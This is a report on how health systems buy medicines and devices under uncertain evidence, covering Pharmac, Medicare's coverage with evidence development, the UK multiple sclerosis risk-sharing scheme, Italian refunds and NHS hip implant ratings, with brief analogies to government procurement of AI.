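The 2022 review was especially critical of how Pharmac treated Māori and Pacific peoples. In 2019/20, spending on drugs listed over the previous decade came to $35 per Māori person and $46 per non-Māori person. Because the Māori population is younger, adjusting for age reverses the gap, to $28 per Māori person and $22 per non-Māori person. The panel noted that Māori also have greater health needs, and it concluded that Pharmac had given too little weight to fairness. According to The Spinoff, the government accepted most of the panel's 33 recommendations. The panel didn't want to replace the fixed budget or the single buyer,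 and doubted that another arrangement would get better prices. Brain Tumour Support NZ's *The Pharmac Review* complained that the review's scope excluded the size of the budget, which it called "the elephant in the room".

### Who can raise the cap

Pharmac must stay within its budget, but ministers decide how large that budget is. Pharmac's *Budget bid information* shows the medicines budget rising from $1.186 billion in 2022/23 to $1.69 billion in 2024/25, an increase of 42% in two years. Much of the money kept existing drugs funded. In *Increased Medicines Access Welcomed Following Budget Boost*, David Seymour, the minister responsible for Pharmac, said the government had inherited a $1.7 billion "funding hole". In June 2024 the government added $600 million for cancer drugs and other treatments.

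The National Party, which leads the government, had promised to fund 13 new cancer drugs. Such a promise partly defeats the purpose of keeping the list secret, because companies learn which drugs ministers want. Companies may also conclude that they would do better by supporting a public campaign for a bigger budget than by cutting their prices. But a budget cap may also be too low, even if it should resist political pressure. If the top third of the waiting list really costs $8,850 per QALY, a tight budget is depriving patients of health gains that would cost very little, and raising it is sensible.

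Budget increases have since slowed to 4% and then 3%. The 2026 budget added $54 million over four years. Breast Cancer Foundation NZ's *Budget 2026 keeps Pharmac afloat, but leaves breast cancer patients waiting* (2026) called this too little. In the New Zealand Government's *Minister sets 2026 expectations for Pharmac; continue upward trajectory* (2026), Seymour told Pharmac to deliver "within its fixed budget" while praising it for advocating more funding. He wants it to give more weight to the wider effects of its decisions on society and public finances, though the government left Pharmac's legal objective unchanged.

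Drug companies have also tried to change the rules through trade policy. According to the Pharmac Review Panel, they campaigned strongly against the Pharmac model during negotiations for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that was then meant to include the United States. The US Trade Representative's annual reports on foreign trade barriers have repeatedly included American companies' complaints about Pharmac. The panel took the campaign as a sign that Pharmac was effective, and thought companies feared that other countries would copy it. New Zealand makes few medicines, so a tariff on drugs would be a weak threat, but tariffs on its other exports could hurt it.

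### Medical devices, without the budget

Pharmac's record with hospital devices helps show where its power over drug companies comes from. It took on devices in 2012 and expected savings similar to those on drugs. But hospitals held the money and didn't have to buy from Pharmac's catalogue, and doctors could order directly from suppliers. In 2018 Pharmac awarded 65% of the market for one type of coronary stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, to a single supplier. The savings were modest. The Pharmac Review Panel explains that if Pharmac had restricted the choice of stents, doctors would have found another way to get the ones they wanted.

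Pharmac's negotiating skill and national scale were not enough for stents, because it was a gatekeeper only for drugs. A government would have the same problem if it wrote central safety terms for AI but let each department buy on other terms.

The panel recommended moving device buying to Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals. Pharmac disagreed, and in September 2025 the government divided the work. Pharmac's *The future of managing hospital medical devices* lists 27 categories that Pharmac leads, including orthopaedic implants, and 28 that Health New Zealand leads, including beds and scanners. The two agencies are now building a single national entry point for device assessments, according to Pharmac's *Improving the assessment of medical devices* (2026). That should make it harder for suppliers to bypass assessment. Health New Zealand still holds the whole device budget,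 so Pharmac can't decide how to spend what it saves by negotiating a cheaper implant.

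## Medicare: paying only while evidence is collected

Medicare doesn't consider price when it decides whether to cover a treatment across the United States. The *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Tracking Sheet* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, states this rule at the start of a 2021 review of new Alzheimer's drugs. The price talks that Congress authorised in 2022 are separate and cover only some drugs. So Medicare can't accept a discount to make up for weak evidence the way NICE does. It can refuse to pay, or it can use coverage with evidence development (CED), which means paying only for patients enrolled in an approved study or registry.

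### The research clause

US law bars Medicare from paying for care that isn't "reasonable and necessary" to diagnose or treat a patient. Another clause lets it pay for care that fails this test if patients receive it as part of certain government-supported research. In 2006, CMS and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) set up coverage with evidence development (CED), relying mainly on that clause.

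The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, has already approved most of these treatments. CMS's *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024), the agency's current guidance, explains why approval may not be enough. The FDA sometimes approves a drug because it improves a scan or a laboratory measurement, while CMS wants to know whether patients live longer or function better. Trials have also tended to include too few people like Medicare's patients, who are older and often have several illnesses.

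CMS normally publishes a proposed decision within six months of opening a review. It then takes public comments for 30 days and issues a final decision within another 60 days. If it chooses CED, it names the gaps in the evidence, and a company, university or medical society can propose a study to fill them. Once CMS and AHRQ approve the study, hospitals treat enrolled patients and bill Medicare. CMS stresses that participation is voluntary, but patients who can't afford to pay for the treatment themselves can get it only by joining the study.

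Medicare pays hospitals and doctors, so they lose money if they ignore the conditions. The pressure on the manufacturer comes through its sales. Coverage with evidence development (CED) gives Medicare no say over the manufacturer's other products or how it runs its business.

### The emphysema trial

Medicare's most informative use of this approach began before CED had a name. In lung volume reduction surgery, a surgeon removes 20% to 35% of each lung from a patient with emphysema so that the healthier tissue left can work better. American surgeons began performing the operation in the 1990s without knowing which patients it helped. Medicare stopped paying for it in general and agreed to pay only within a randomised trial, the National Emphysema Treatment Trial. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Patients With Severe Emphysema Benefit From Surgery, Government Study Shows* (2003) calls the trial an "unprecedented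 collaboration" between Medicare and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An operation has no manufacturer to fund a study, so the NIH paid for the research and Medicare paid for the care.

The trial ran at 17 centres. All patients first had six to ten weeks of rehabilitation, so the researchers were comparing surgery with good medical care. They then randomly assigned 1,218 people, 608 to surgery and 610 to continued medical treatment. These were only 32.2% of the people screened, according to a CMS evidence table.

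An independent board monitored the results, and by June 2001 it had identified a group of patients for whom the surgery raised the risk of death. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, describes them as people who could blow out no more than 20% of the predicted amount of air in one second, and who also had either emphysema spread evenly through the lungs or lungs that were very poor at absorbing gas. They made up 140 of the 1,033 patients enrolled by then. *Patients at high risk of death after lung-volume-reduction surgery* (2001) reports that 16% of the 69 who had the operation died within 30 days, compared with none of the 70 on medical treatment. That is about 11 deaths across 17 hospitals, so a surgeon who saw one could easily have blamed the disease.

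Across the whole trial, 7.9% of patients who had surgery died within 90 days, compared with 1.3% of those who didn't, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Results National Emphysema Treatment Trial* (2003). By the end of the follow-up, 26% had died in each group. Surgery therefore carried an early risk and didn't extend life on average, but results differed greatly among patients. *A randomized trial comparing lung-volume-reduction surgery with medical therapy for severe emphysema* (2003) found that surgery roughly halved the risk of death for patients with damage mainly in the upper lungs and a low capacity for exercise. RT Magazine's *New Results Show That Some Severe Emphysema Patients Continue to Benefit* reports that longer follow-up, averaging 4.3 years, confirmed the benefit for these patients.

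Medicare then covered the operation for patients who met criteria drawn from the trial, but it paid for fewer than 500 operations between January 2004 and September 2006. Some of that restraint was intended, since the trial had shown surgeons whom to turn away. But the trial had also identified patients who would probably live longer with surgery, and some of them must have gone without it, perhaps because a 7.9% chance of dying within three months of surgery frightened them or their doctors.

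By refusing to pay for the operation outside the trial, Medicare also protected the comparison between surgery and medical treatment. Walker and colleagues warned that patients won't volunteer for a study of something they can already get. In this trial, only 5.4% of the medical group had the operation elsewhere. If Medicare had paid for it everywhere, many more would probably have left the trial to get it, and the researchers might have missed both the harm and the benefit.

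### Heart valves and the national registry

The aortic valve controls blood flow out of the heart, and in some older people it stiffens and narrows. In transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), a doctor threads a new valve through a blood vessel instead of opening the chest. Medicare can limit access to this procedure because most of the patients are over 65. More than 3% of its members in that age group have severe narrowing, according to a Medicare memo cited in Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait* (2026).

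Medicare began covering TAVR through CED in 2012 for patients with symptoms. Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR* lists the main conditions. Hospitals and their heart teams had to perform a minimum number of procedures and take part in a national registry with outside audits. The approved registry belongs to the Society of Thoracic Surgeons and the American College of Cardiology.

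The minimum numbers were meant to ensure that experienced practitioners performed the procedure, but they also kept it out of smaller hospitals. Citeline's *CMS Is Taking Another Look At Its TAVR Coverage Rules* reports that three California physicians asked CMS to reconsider, arguing that patients at those hospitals were losing a gentler alternative to open surgery. In 2019 CMS kept CED but gave hospitals more flexible ways to qualify (American Hospital Association, *Medicare updates national coverage policy for heart procedure*, 2019).

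The registry has been good at showing what happens to patients in ordinary hospitals. In 2017 the FDA used its data to approve one valve for patients whose earlier surgical valve had failed. Researchers have also used it to look for the causes of strokes. In October 2026 Walter reported in *Strokes after TAVR remain a problem* that the stroke rate had stopped falling, and that strokes in hospital were more common with self-expanding valves and when doctors did not insert the valve through the groin artery. Doctors choose the valve and route to suit the patient, so these patterns may partly reflect which patients were sicker to begin with.

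A registry of people who received a valve can't show how they would have fared without one. Patients with severe narrowing but no symptoms needed that comparison, and Medicare wouldn't pay for their TAVR until they developed symptoms. EARLY TAVR, a randomised trial of 901 such patients, found that they did better with prompt treatment than under observation. Edwards Lifesciences, which leads the market for these valves, sponsored the trial and stood to gain a large group of new customers from a good result. The FDA approved the wider use of Edwards's valve in April 2025, and the company then asked CMS to reopen its coverage decision.

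CMS finished that review in September 2026. Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026) reports that CMS ended CED for patients with symptoms and extended coverage to patients without them, for whom hospitals must still collect evidence. The original requirement had lasted 14 years, and the formal review that ended most of it took nine months.

The medical societies did not object to ending CED for patients with symptoms, but they wanted to keep the registry. CMS's June proposal had dropped the minimum number of procedures for hospitals, according to SCAI's *Proposed TAVR NCD Released* (2026). It also did not explicitly require hospitals to join a registry, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026). SCAI, a society of heart specialists who work with catheters, and two other societies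 asked for a mandatory audited registry and for CED to continue for newly approved valves and for patients with unusual valve anatomy (SCAI (2026)). Twenty groups, including the National Consumers League (2026), called the end of CED for patients with symptoms "overdue".

Two of the three societies own the registry, and hospitals pay fees to use it, so those two societies have a financial interest in keeping it compulsory. The societies' argument is still good, because new models of valve keep arriving and, if reporting becomes optional, the hospitals with the worst results have the most reason to stop. Approved studies can answer some questions about new models without a universal registry, but each study eventually ends and covers only the hospitals that join it. CMS's *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* lists one that CMS approved in April 2026, a trial comparing a new valve, DurAVR,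 with valves already on sale.

### Antibodies against amyloid

In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The FDA used its accelerated pathway, which accepts a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case a fall in amyloid. It was still disputed whether the drug slowed the decline in patients' memory and thinking. CMS's chief medical officer warned of harms ranging from headaches and falls to more serious complications, and in January 2022 CMS proposed to pay for such drugs only within clinical trials.

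The final decision in April 2022 covered the whole class of drugs. Pink Sheet's *Medicare Alzheimer’s Decision Varies Evidence Mandate For Accelerated vs. Traditional Approvals* describes it as a two-tier approach to evidence. If a drug had only accelerated approval, Medicare would pay for it in a randomised controlled trial. If the FDA had given it traditional approval, which requires better evidence that patients benefit, Medicare would pay in a wider range of approved studies, including ones based on a registry. A company could therefore get easier terms from Medicare by meeting the FDA's higher standard.

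Aduhelm never reached the second level, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. Most of its potential customers were over 65, so Medicare's decision had closed off nearly all of its American market even though the drug was legal to sell.

The rule was harder to defend for the next drug, Eisai and Biogen's lecanemab, which slowed patients' decline in a large trial. The Alzheimer's Association asked CMS to drop CED for the whole class of drugs, arguing that the agency had written its rule before this evidence existed. CMS refused in February 2023, despite pressure from patient groups and members of both parties in Congress (Serebrov, 2023, *US CMS refuses to budge on coverage of Alzheimer’s drugs*). CMS wrote that it refused because the FDA had not yet assessed the drug's clinical benefit. This was an odd position for an agency that also says FDA approval doesn't settle whether Medicare should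 pay, but it gave CMS a fixed test to cite under pressure.

The FDA gave lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, traditional approval in July 2023. Medicare then began paying for patients with mild cognitive impairment or dementia from Alzheimer's if their doctor took part in a registry. The companies wanted that condition removed too. CMS tried to make participation easy by building its own free registry. Doctors enter data at the start of treatment and then every six months for up to two years, according to Pink Sheet's *Broader Medicare Coverage For Leqembi Begins As CMS-Backed Registry Opens For Business*.

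Making the registry easier to use also made it less informative. Citeline's *Medicare’s Alzheimer’s Drug Registry* notes that the short list of required data could leave CMS unable to answer some of its own questions. CMS planned to fill the gaps with Medicare's billing records, which show hospital stays and other treatment. Citeline's *New Model For Real World Evidence?* reports that Sean Tunis, a former CMS official, doubted this would produce good enough data within two years. Bills can show that a patient was hospitalized with a brain bleed, but they are little help in judging whether her memory is failing more slowly than it would have without the drug. Like the valve registry, this one has no randomly chosen group of untreated patients.

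The 2022 decision has no expiry date, so its conditions remain until CMS reopens it and removes them. The earliest Leqembi patients reached the end of their two years in the summer of 2025. By July 2026 some opponents were campaigning against CED altogether. In their letter on heart valves, the National Consumers League and its allies asked CMS to reconsider the whole method, which they say interferes with medicine and affects millions of people's access to care each year. CMS holds that CED generally widens access, because Medicare could not otherwise cover these treatments. Which side is right depends on what Medicare would do without CED. It would probably have refused to pay for Aduhelm, but it might well have paid for Leqembi without conditions after traditional approval. In that case the registry only burdened doctors and patients, unless it produces evidence they can use.

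### How often the evidence arrives

By August 2024 CMS had made 27 coverage decisions that required CED. CMS counts more than 120 approved studies and five registries under those decisions:

| Outcome by August 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Approved studies that had produced evidence | 42 of more than 120 |
| Treatments or tests with evidence from at least one study | 14 of 27 |
| CED requirements that ended with national coverage | 3 of 27 |

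About a third of the studies had produced evidence, covering roughly half of the topics. Some of the others were still running, so the final share will be higher, but a study can produce evidence without answering CMS's question. It is more worrying that only three requirements had ended after nearly two decades. CMS's count doesn't show how long each requirement lasted, but the heart valve case shows that one can last 14 years even for a very successful treatment with a large registry. Frontier AI developers replace their models within months, so a government that copied CED at that speed would learn about models that nobody used any more.

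One reason for the delay is that a company may be better off without an answer. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year from a device that Medicare covers through a registry, and a randomised trial would cost $40 million. A good result would raise its yearly profit to $60 million, and a bad one would end its sales. Even with an 80% chance of success, the company's expected profit after the trial would be only $48 million a year, so it is better off staying with the registry. If Medicare would stop paying without a trial, the company would be choosing between an expected $48 million a year and nothing, and the trial would pay for itself in ten months. England's reformed Cancer Drugs Fund puts companies in much the same position.

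The questions are often vague as well. If CMS asks for data on how patients fare in everyday practice without saying what result would count as success, nobody can tell when the study has answered the question. Funding is also uncertain, because CED covers the patient's treatment while the cost of collecting and analysing the data usually falls on others. The NIH paid in the emphysema trial, and Edwards paid when it saw a new market. If a treatment has no wealthy manufacturer, or its manufacturer already has all the customers it wants, the study may never start.

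### The 2024 guidance

CMS rewrote its standards for studies in 2024, after a report from AHRQ and a meeting of outside advisers. There are now 17. Before a study starts, its sponsor must give CMS a full protocol and a schedule for enrolling patients and reporting results. The sponsor must also agree with CMS and AHRQ on how large a benefit would count as success. It must make the final results public within 12 months of the study's main completion date, whether or not they favour the treatment. CMS also accepts designs other than randomised trials where they can answer the question, which should make some studies cheaper.

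CMS now says that coverage with evidence development (CED) should have a time limit. It plans to re-examine the evidence on a date tied to the completion of an approved study. Anyone may ask CMS to reopen a decision sooner.

Patient advocates remained concerned. The Alliance for Aging Research said in its *Statement on Restrictive Medicare Coverage Policies that Mandate Clinical Study Participation* (2024) that the new policies would further reduce access to treatments the FDA had already approved. A buyer that wants evidence would instead find the guidance too lenient. If the review date depends on a study finishing, a sponsor can postpone the review by running late. The guidance sets no penalty for missing the agreed schedule, and it isn't binding on CMS. CMS can still stop paying for a treatment if the sponsor never delivers the evidence, but by then doctors may have been using it for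 years.

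## Multiple sclerosis drugs in Britain and cancer drugs in Italy: prices tied to results

Medicare and England's reformed Cancer Drugs Fund both make continued payment depend on new evidence. A health system can instead pay for every eligible patient from the start and agree with the company that the price will fall if the drug works less well than expected. The buyer should then end up paying only for the benefit patients receive. Britain made such an agreement in 2002 for four drugs against multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease of the nervous system that disables people over decades. Italy began using managed entry agreements in 2006, and many of its cancer drug contracts require the company to give money back when the drug fails in a particular patient.

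### The agreement of 2002

In January 2002, NICE turned down the four MS drugs, glatiramer acetate and three versions of interferon beta. Trials lasting two or three years had shown that the drugs reduced relapses by about 30%, but were too short to show whether they prevented long-term disability. In *Modelling the cost effectiveness of interferon beta and glatiramer acetate*, the published version of the analysis made for NICE, Chilcott, McCabe and colleagues thought the drugs unlikely to cost less than £40,000 per QALY. Patient groups, doctors' organisations and the companies opposed the refusal, and NICE itself invited the government to find a cost-effective way of buying the drugs.

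The Department of Health's *Cost effective provision of disease modifying therapies for people with multiple sclerosis* (2002) contains the full terms of the deal. The government set a target of £36,000 per QALY, although NICE had usually accepted about £30,000 or less. It justified the higher figure by citing benefits that NICE's model left out, such as milder relapses and savings in social care. Three of the four drugs came down in price at the start, and a year's treatment then cost between £5,823 and £8,942. The government expected 7,500 to 9,000 patients in England and Wales to be eligible, at a cost of about £50 million a year. By law, local NHS bodies had to pay for every eligible patient's treatment.

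Doctors would score the disability of several thousand of these patients every year for ten years, on a scale from 0 (normal) to 10 (death from MS). Every two years, analysts would work out how far each drug had fallen short:

shortfall = (expected benefit − actual benefit) ÷ expected benefit

The benefit was the disability patients avoided compared with similar untreated people. If it fell short of what was expected by more than 20% at the first review, or more than 10% at a later one, the price would drop until the drug again cost £36,000 per QALY. The cut applied to future sales, so the NHS would not recover earlier overpayments unless the company left the scheme early.

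This formula is very sensitive to the estimate of how much untreated patients would worsen. In a simplified example, the estimate is 1.0 point and the drug is expected to reduce this by 30%, to 0.7. If treated patients worsen by 0.85, the drug has prevented 0.15 points of worsening instead of the expected 0.30. The shortfall is 50%, and the company loses almost half its price. But if untreated patients would really have worsened by 1.15, the drug has prevented 0.30 points instead of the expected 0.345. The shortfall is then only 13%, and the company would keep its full price at the first review.

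The scheme had no untreated patients to use as a comparison group. Pickin, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study*, explain that many patients and doctors would have rejected a trial in which some people got no treatment. The companies also refused to let researchers randomise patients between their drugs, which would at least have shown which drug worked best. The scheme relied instead on the records of about 1,000 patients in Ontario, Canada.

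### A shortfall of 113%

By April 2005 about 5,560 patients at 70 centres had joined the monitoring study. The analysis of their first two years of treatment did not appear until December 2009, more than seven years after the first prescriptions. In PharmaTimes' *Govt/industry risk-sharing scheme "is failing MS patients"* (2009), the MS Society, a patients' charity, complained about the delay.

*Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme* (Boggild, Palace and colleagues, 2009) reported a shortfall of 113%. A drug with no benefit would have a shortfall of 100%, so the treated patients had done slightly worse than the model predicted for them without treatment. Under the agreed rule, the price should have fallen to almost nothing. *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5*, an article by Straight Statistics, a group that campaigned against the misuse of statistics, argues that the companies would have had to pay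 the NHS to use their drugs. That may go too far, because the formula left out the drugs' effect on relapses, which NICE had accepted. But relapses made up only a small part of the expected benefit.

The responsible committee decided it was "premature" to change any price, and the NHS kept paying. The committee had some grounds for this, because the result depended heavily on the method of analysis. The main analysis had adjusted patients' starting scores by a "no improvement" rule. With the raw scores, the shortfall became −72%, meaning the drugs had done far better than promised. With a different way of filling in missing scores, it was 156%. Only 1,479 of 3,686 patients had a valid score at two years, according to Straight Statistics' *Desperate Hubris*.

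Much of the trouble came from the smoothed disability scores in the Ontario records, since real scores go up and down. Pickin and colleagues found that 913 patients had improved on average since starting treatment and 1,195 had got worse. Over only two years, the result depends heavily on how the analyst treats these ups and downs.

In June 2010 the *BMJ* published four papers on the scheme. The Pharma Letter's *UK's MS drug 'risk-sharing' scheme 'a costly failure' for the NHS* (2010) reports the critics' verdict and their estimate that a prompt review after two years could have saved £250 million. That sum is about five years of the scheme's whole drug bill, so the critics seem to have assumed that the NHS would have stopped paying altogether. McCabe, Chilcott and colleagues (2010), in *Continuing the multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme is unjustified*, criticised the decision to leave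 prices unchanged. Several of them had worked on the original analysis for NICE.

Neil Scolding, a neurologist, defended the scheme by arguing that its study proved little, because it had no blinding or randomisation, used a historical control group and measured disability badly. He was largely right about the study, but the parties had agreed to set prices based on its results. The government defended the scheme on the grounds that it had given patients access to treatment. The Department of Health's *Equality Impact Screening Assessment Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme* counts about 12,000 people treated, a network of over 70 specialist centres and more than 200 specialist nurses, many in posts the scheme helped to pay for. These were real benefits, but the NHS didn't use the pricing formula and could have had them without it.

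### The ten-year results

The analysts replaced the Ontario records with records of 978 patients in British Columbia and added a second statistical model. Prices were meant to depend on results in patients with relapsing-remitting MS. In that group, after six years, the drugs appeared to slow disability by 24% on one model and 40% on the other. UK Medicines Information's *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of interferon beta and glatiramer acetate* summarises the finding that the drugs met the £36,000 target when the results were projected over 20 years.

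Palace, Duddy and colleagues (2018) published the final results, for 4,862 patients, in *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis*. By then the estimates for relapsing-remitting patients had fallen to 14% and 31%. For all patients they were 7% and 28%, although the lower figure rose to 24% when the model allowed the speed of the disease to change over time. Treated patients took an estimated 12.5 years to need a stick to walk 100 metres, compared with 8.4 years without treatment, but the benefit seemed to fade with time.

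The comparison patients were still Canadians from an earlier period, 1980 to 1995. Pickin and colleagues had warned that MS may be becoming milder. If so, the British patients would have done better than the Canadians even without the drugs, which could explain some of the apparent benefit. But a four-year delay is large enough that the drugs probably did some good, and a price near zero in 2009 would have been a mistake. The critics were still right that the contract had failed to set a price. For years the NHS paid roughly what it had agreed to in 2002, without knowing whether the drugs were worth it.

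The companies kept their price for as long as the evidence was in doubt, so they had little reason to hurry. The 2002 agreement had a better rule for exceptional cases. If a company based its target on data that NICE had not accepted, the NHS would start at a lower price and raise it only if patients did well. This reversed the "burden of proof", in the agreement's words, so a slow or inconclusive study would cost the company money. A government could likewise hold back part of an AI vendor's price until an agreed evaluation is complete.

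### Who judged the results

The agreement gave decisions on price to an adjudication group with an independent chair and a statistician. Its other members were to come from the patient charities, the neurologists' association, the health departments and the drug industry, all of which had negotiated or supported the deal. The local NHS bodies that paid for the drugs had no seat, and according to Straight Statistics they weren't represented on the later scientific advisory group either.

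One of the charities, the MS Trust, owned the data and held the contract with the company that analysed them. It had campaigned for the NHS to fund the drugs and appealed against NICE's refusal. McCabe and colleagues blamed the trust's role for the slow publication. The four manufacturers and the government split the central costs of the study equally. A government official who had helped to negotiate the scheme co-wrote the 2009 paper.

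None of this shows that anyone distorted the results. Boggild and colleagues say that a group independent of the sponsors interpreted them, and by the final analysis the companies attended the advisory group only as observers. But when the first results were ambiguous, the people deciding the next step mostly had reasons to keep the scheme going. A steep price cut might have driven a company out and taken a drug away from new patients, and it would also have signaled to other countries that the drug didn't work. The agreement acknowledges the possible effect on the companies' global business. It also presumes that nobody will publish results for a single product without its maker's consent, which the maker could not unreasonably withhold.

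When the government put the work out to tender again, the university team that first ran the study decided not to apply because the team was unhappy with the new terms on data access and the right to publish. A contract research company took over.

Local NHS bodies could not pressure the companies by buying other drugs. A government notice, *A reminder about the Multiple Sclerosis risk sharing scheme*, told them that they had a legal duty to comply and must not move patients to drugs outside the scheme to save money, as some had been doing. The high price may also have helped later drugs. Straight Statistics' *NICE and public health science challenged by MS risk sharing scheme* describes the complaint that NICE went on to compare newer MS treatments with these four. If the existing drug is overpriced, a new one can be priced as high and still look like good value.

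### Refunds in Italy

Italy's refund contracts need no comparison group because each refund depends on how one patient responds. The Italian medicines agency runs online registries for the drugs covered. A hospital doctor records that the patient qualifies, then enters the treatment given and how the patient has responded by a set date. If the drug has failed, the hospital claims back all or part of the drug's cost, depending on the contract.

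The answer comes within months but is less informative, partly because some patients would have improved without the drug. In cancer, the usual measure is whether the tumour has shrunk or stopped growing. Dias, Godman and colleagues warn in *An integrative review of Managed Entry Agreements* that improvement on such measures may not lead to better outcomes for patients with solid tumours.

Refunds can also be a small share of spending even when a drug often fails. Suppose 100 patients start a cancer drug that costs €10,000 for a full course, and 40 of them don't respond. Doctors check after a quarter of the course and stop treatment in those 40, who have each used €2,500 worth of the drug. The hospital has spent €600,000 on the patients who responded and €100,000 on the others. A full refund for the others returns 14% of the total, and a half refund returns 7%. If the hospital files only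 half of its claims, a half refund returns less than 4%. A low refund total could therefore mean that the drug works well, that the contract is generous to the company, or that hospitals aren't claiming. The company can also set a higher price to cover the refunds it expects to pay.

A buyer that waits for a drug to work before paying has no money to reclaim if it fails. In 2007 the makers of several Alzheimer's drugs agreed to supply Italy with the first three months of treatment free. The health service paid only for patients who had met their treatment goals by then, and for no more than two years. Estonia pays for a drug for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder, only after four specialists have confirmed that it is helping the patient. Both examples come from *Performance-based managed entry agreements for new medicines in OECD countries* (Wenzl and Chapman, 2019), a review for the OECD,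 an organisation of mostly rich countries.

Italy's health service had earlier held back funding for donepezil and similar Alzheimer's drugs because it doubted that they worked, so patients paid the full cost. After a study across 500 specialist units found benefits like those in the trials, the health service began to pay in full for patients treated at specialist clinics.

### What the OECD review found

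By 2019, at least 28 of the 41 countries in the OECD or the European Union had used managed entry agreements of some kind, and 23 had used agreements tied to how well the drug performs. Most agreements are simpler, often just a secret discount. Wenzl and Chapman found that even when a contract refers to results, the main aim is often to save money. Ardito, Ciani and Drummond (2024), in *Design and Features of Pricing and Payment Schemes for Health Technologies*, counted 70 types of payment scheme, two-thirds of which had been used. Germany has extended outcome-linked prices to health apps.

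Much less is known about whether these contracts work. Few countries have formally evaluated theirs, and secrecy prevents outsiders from doing so. Contracts often keep even the clinical results confidential. Wenzl and Chapman consider this an ethical problem because patients and doctors elsewhere could use the results. Refund contracts like Italy's may produce no general evidence, since health services don't always combine individual patients' records after settling the payments.

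Agreements that fund a drug while researchers study it have "a poor track record of reducing uncertainty", according to the review. Dias and colleagues report a common belief that these agreements are also harder to end than to start. Some countries have reformed them, and others are abandoning them. One alternative is to start by covering a new drug only for certain groups of patients and add others if better evidence arrives. If it never does, the health service doesn't have to take the drug away from anyone.

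## Hip implants in England: a ten-year failure limit and a national registry

The agreements in Britain and Italy each set terms for a single drug, but the NHS standard for artificial hips is public, applies to every maker and is stricter than the law. In 2000 NICE, which also appraises drugs for the NHS, advised hospitals to choose hips that surgeons have to replace in no more than 10% of patients within ten years. It cut the limit to 5% in 2014.

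### What European approval required

An artificial hip has a metal stem that fits into the thigh bone and a ball that turns in a cup fixed to the pelvis. If it fails, a surgeon replaces some or all of it in a second operation, called a revision. The High Court of Justice's *The DePuy Pinnacle Metal on Metal Hip Litigation* (2018) notes that revisions generally carry more risk and have worse results than first operations. British surgeons perform about 100,000 hip replacements a year.

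Around 2000, a company could sell a hip implant throughout the European Union once it had a CE mark, which private organisations granted on behalf of governments. *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011) explains that the maker didn't have to test the implant in patients first. It could rely on tests in laboratory machines that simulate walking, and on the implant's similarity to one already on sale. Tucker, a surgeon who chairs the panel that now rates hip implants for the NHS, estimates in *Improving the Safety of Legacy and New Implants in Today's Europe* (2023) that more than 90% of implants got their CE mark through similarity to an existing one.

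Similar hip implants can perform very differently. 3M made what Tucker calls a "minor change" to its Capital hip, and it had a big effect on patients. The hip's recall in the late 1990s led to a government investigation. The NHS also had no good way to spot such failures. A health minister told Parliament that the department couldn't count revisions because its hospital statistics didn't identify individual patients (Hansard, 2003).

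### The limit and the registry

To meet the original limit in full, a hip needed at least ten years of results from several hospitals. NICE's *Guidance on the selection of prostheses for primary total hip replacement* (2000) also accepted hips with three years of results if they were on course to meet the limit, subject to annual review. Any other hip was supposed to be tested in a comparative clinical study before the NHS used it routinely. The standard didn't force hospitals to spend more, because many of the hips with the best long-term evidence were among the cheapest. The BBC reported hip prices from £400 to about £2,000.

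In 2002 the government set up the National Joint Registry, which records joint replacements and revisions. Hospitals have to report to it, so analysts can track how long each type of hip implant lasts before it fails.

By 2013 the 10% limit was too easy to meet. NICE's *Arthritis of the hip (end stage)* (2013) found that total hip replacements had revision rates far below 10%, so a mediocre implant could pass while failing much more often than its competitors. NICE's *Recommendations* (2014) lowered the limit to 5%, including for implants whose makers could only project a ten-year rate.

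### How the panel rates a hip

NICE's *Clinical need and practice* explains that the NHS's purchasing agency created the Orthopaedic Data Evaluation Panel (ODEP) to check which hip implants met the limit. The panel has about 50 unpaid members, mostly senior surgeons, along with statisticians, purchasing experts and retired employees of implant makers. Many of the surgeons have helped design joint replacements, so they know the products well but aren't complete outsiders. The NHS pays the panel's expenses, and makers pay nothing for a rating.

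The maker collects the data and reports on a standard form how many patients, surgeons and hospitals used the hip, how many revisions followed, and the reasons for them, such as infection, loosening or dislocation. The maker can take the data from registries, trials or its own records. The panel can ask a registry to confirm any figures that came from it.

Each rating has a number for the years of follow-up and a letter for the strength of the evidence. Tucker gives these requirements for total hip replacements:

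| Years of follow-up | Minimum number of patients | Revision limit for A* | Revision limit for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 250 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 350 | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 500 | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| 13 | 500 | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 15 | 500 | 8.0% | 10.0% |

To allow for chance, a hip meets one of these limits only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its revision rate is below the limit. Suppose 20 of 500 patients need a revision within ten years. The observed rate is 4%, but the upper end is about 6%, so the hip gets an A instead of an A*. If 200 of 5,000 patients need one, the rate is still 4% but the upper end is about 4.6%, so the hip gets an A*. This gives a company that wants the best rating a reason to collect more data.

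The panel also gives B ratings, which are much easier to earn, to hips with few patients. For a ten-year B, only the lower end of the range of plausible failure rates has to be below 5%. A hip that failed in 8 of 100 patients would pass, because its true failure rate could be as low as about 4%. A B is therefore weaker evidence than an A* that a hip is good, and may mean only that nobody has shown it to be bad.

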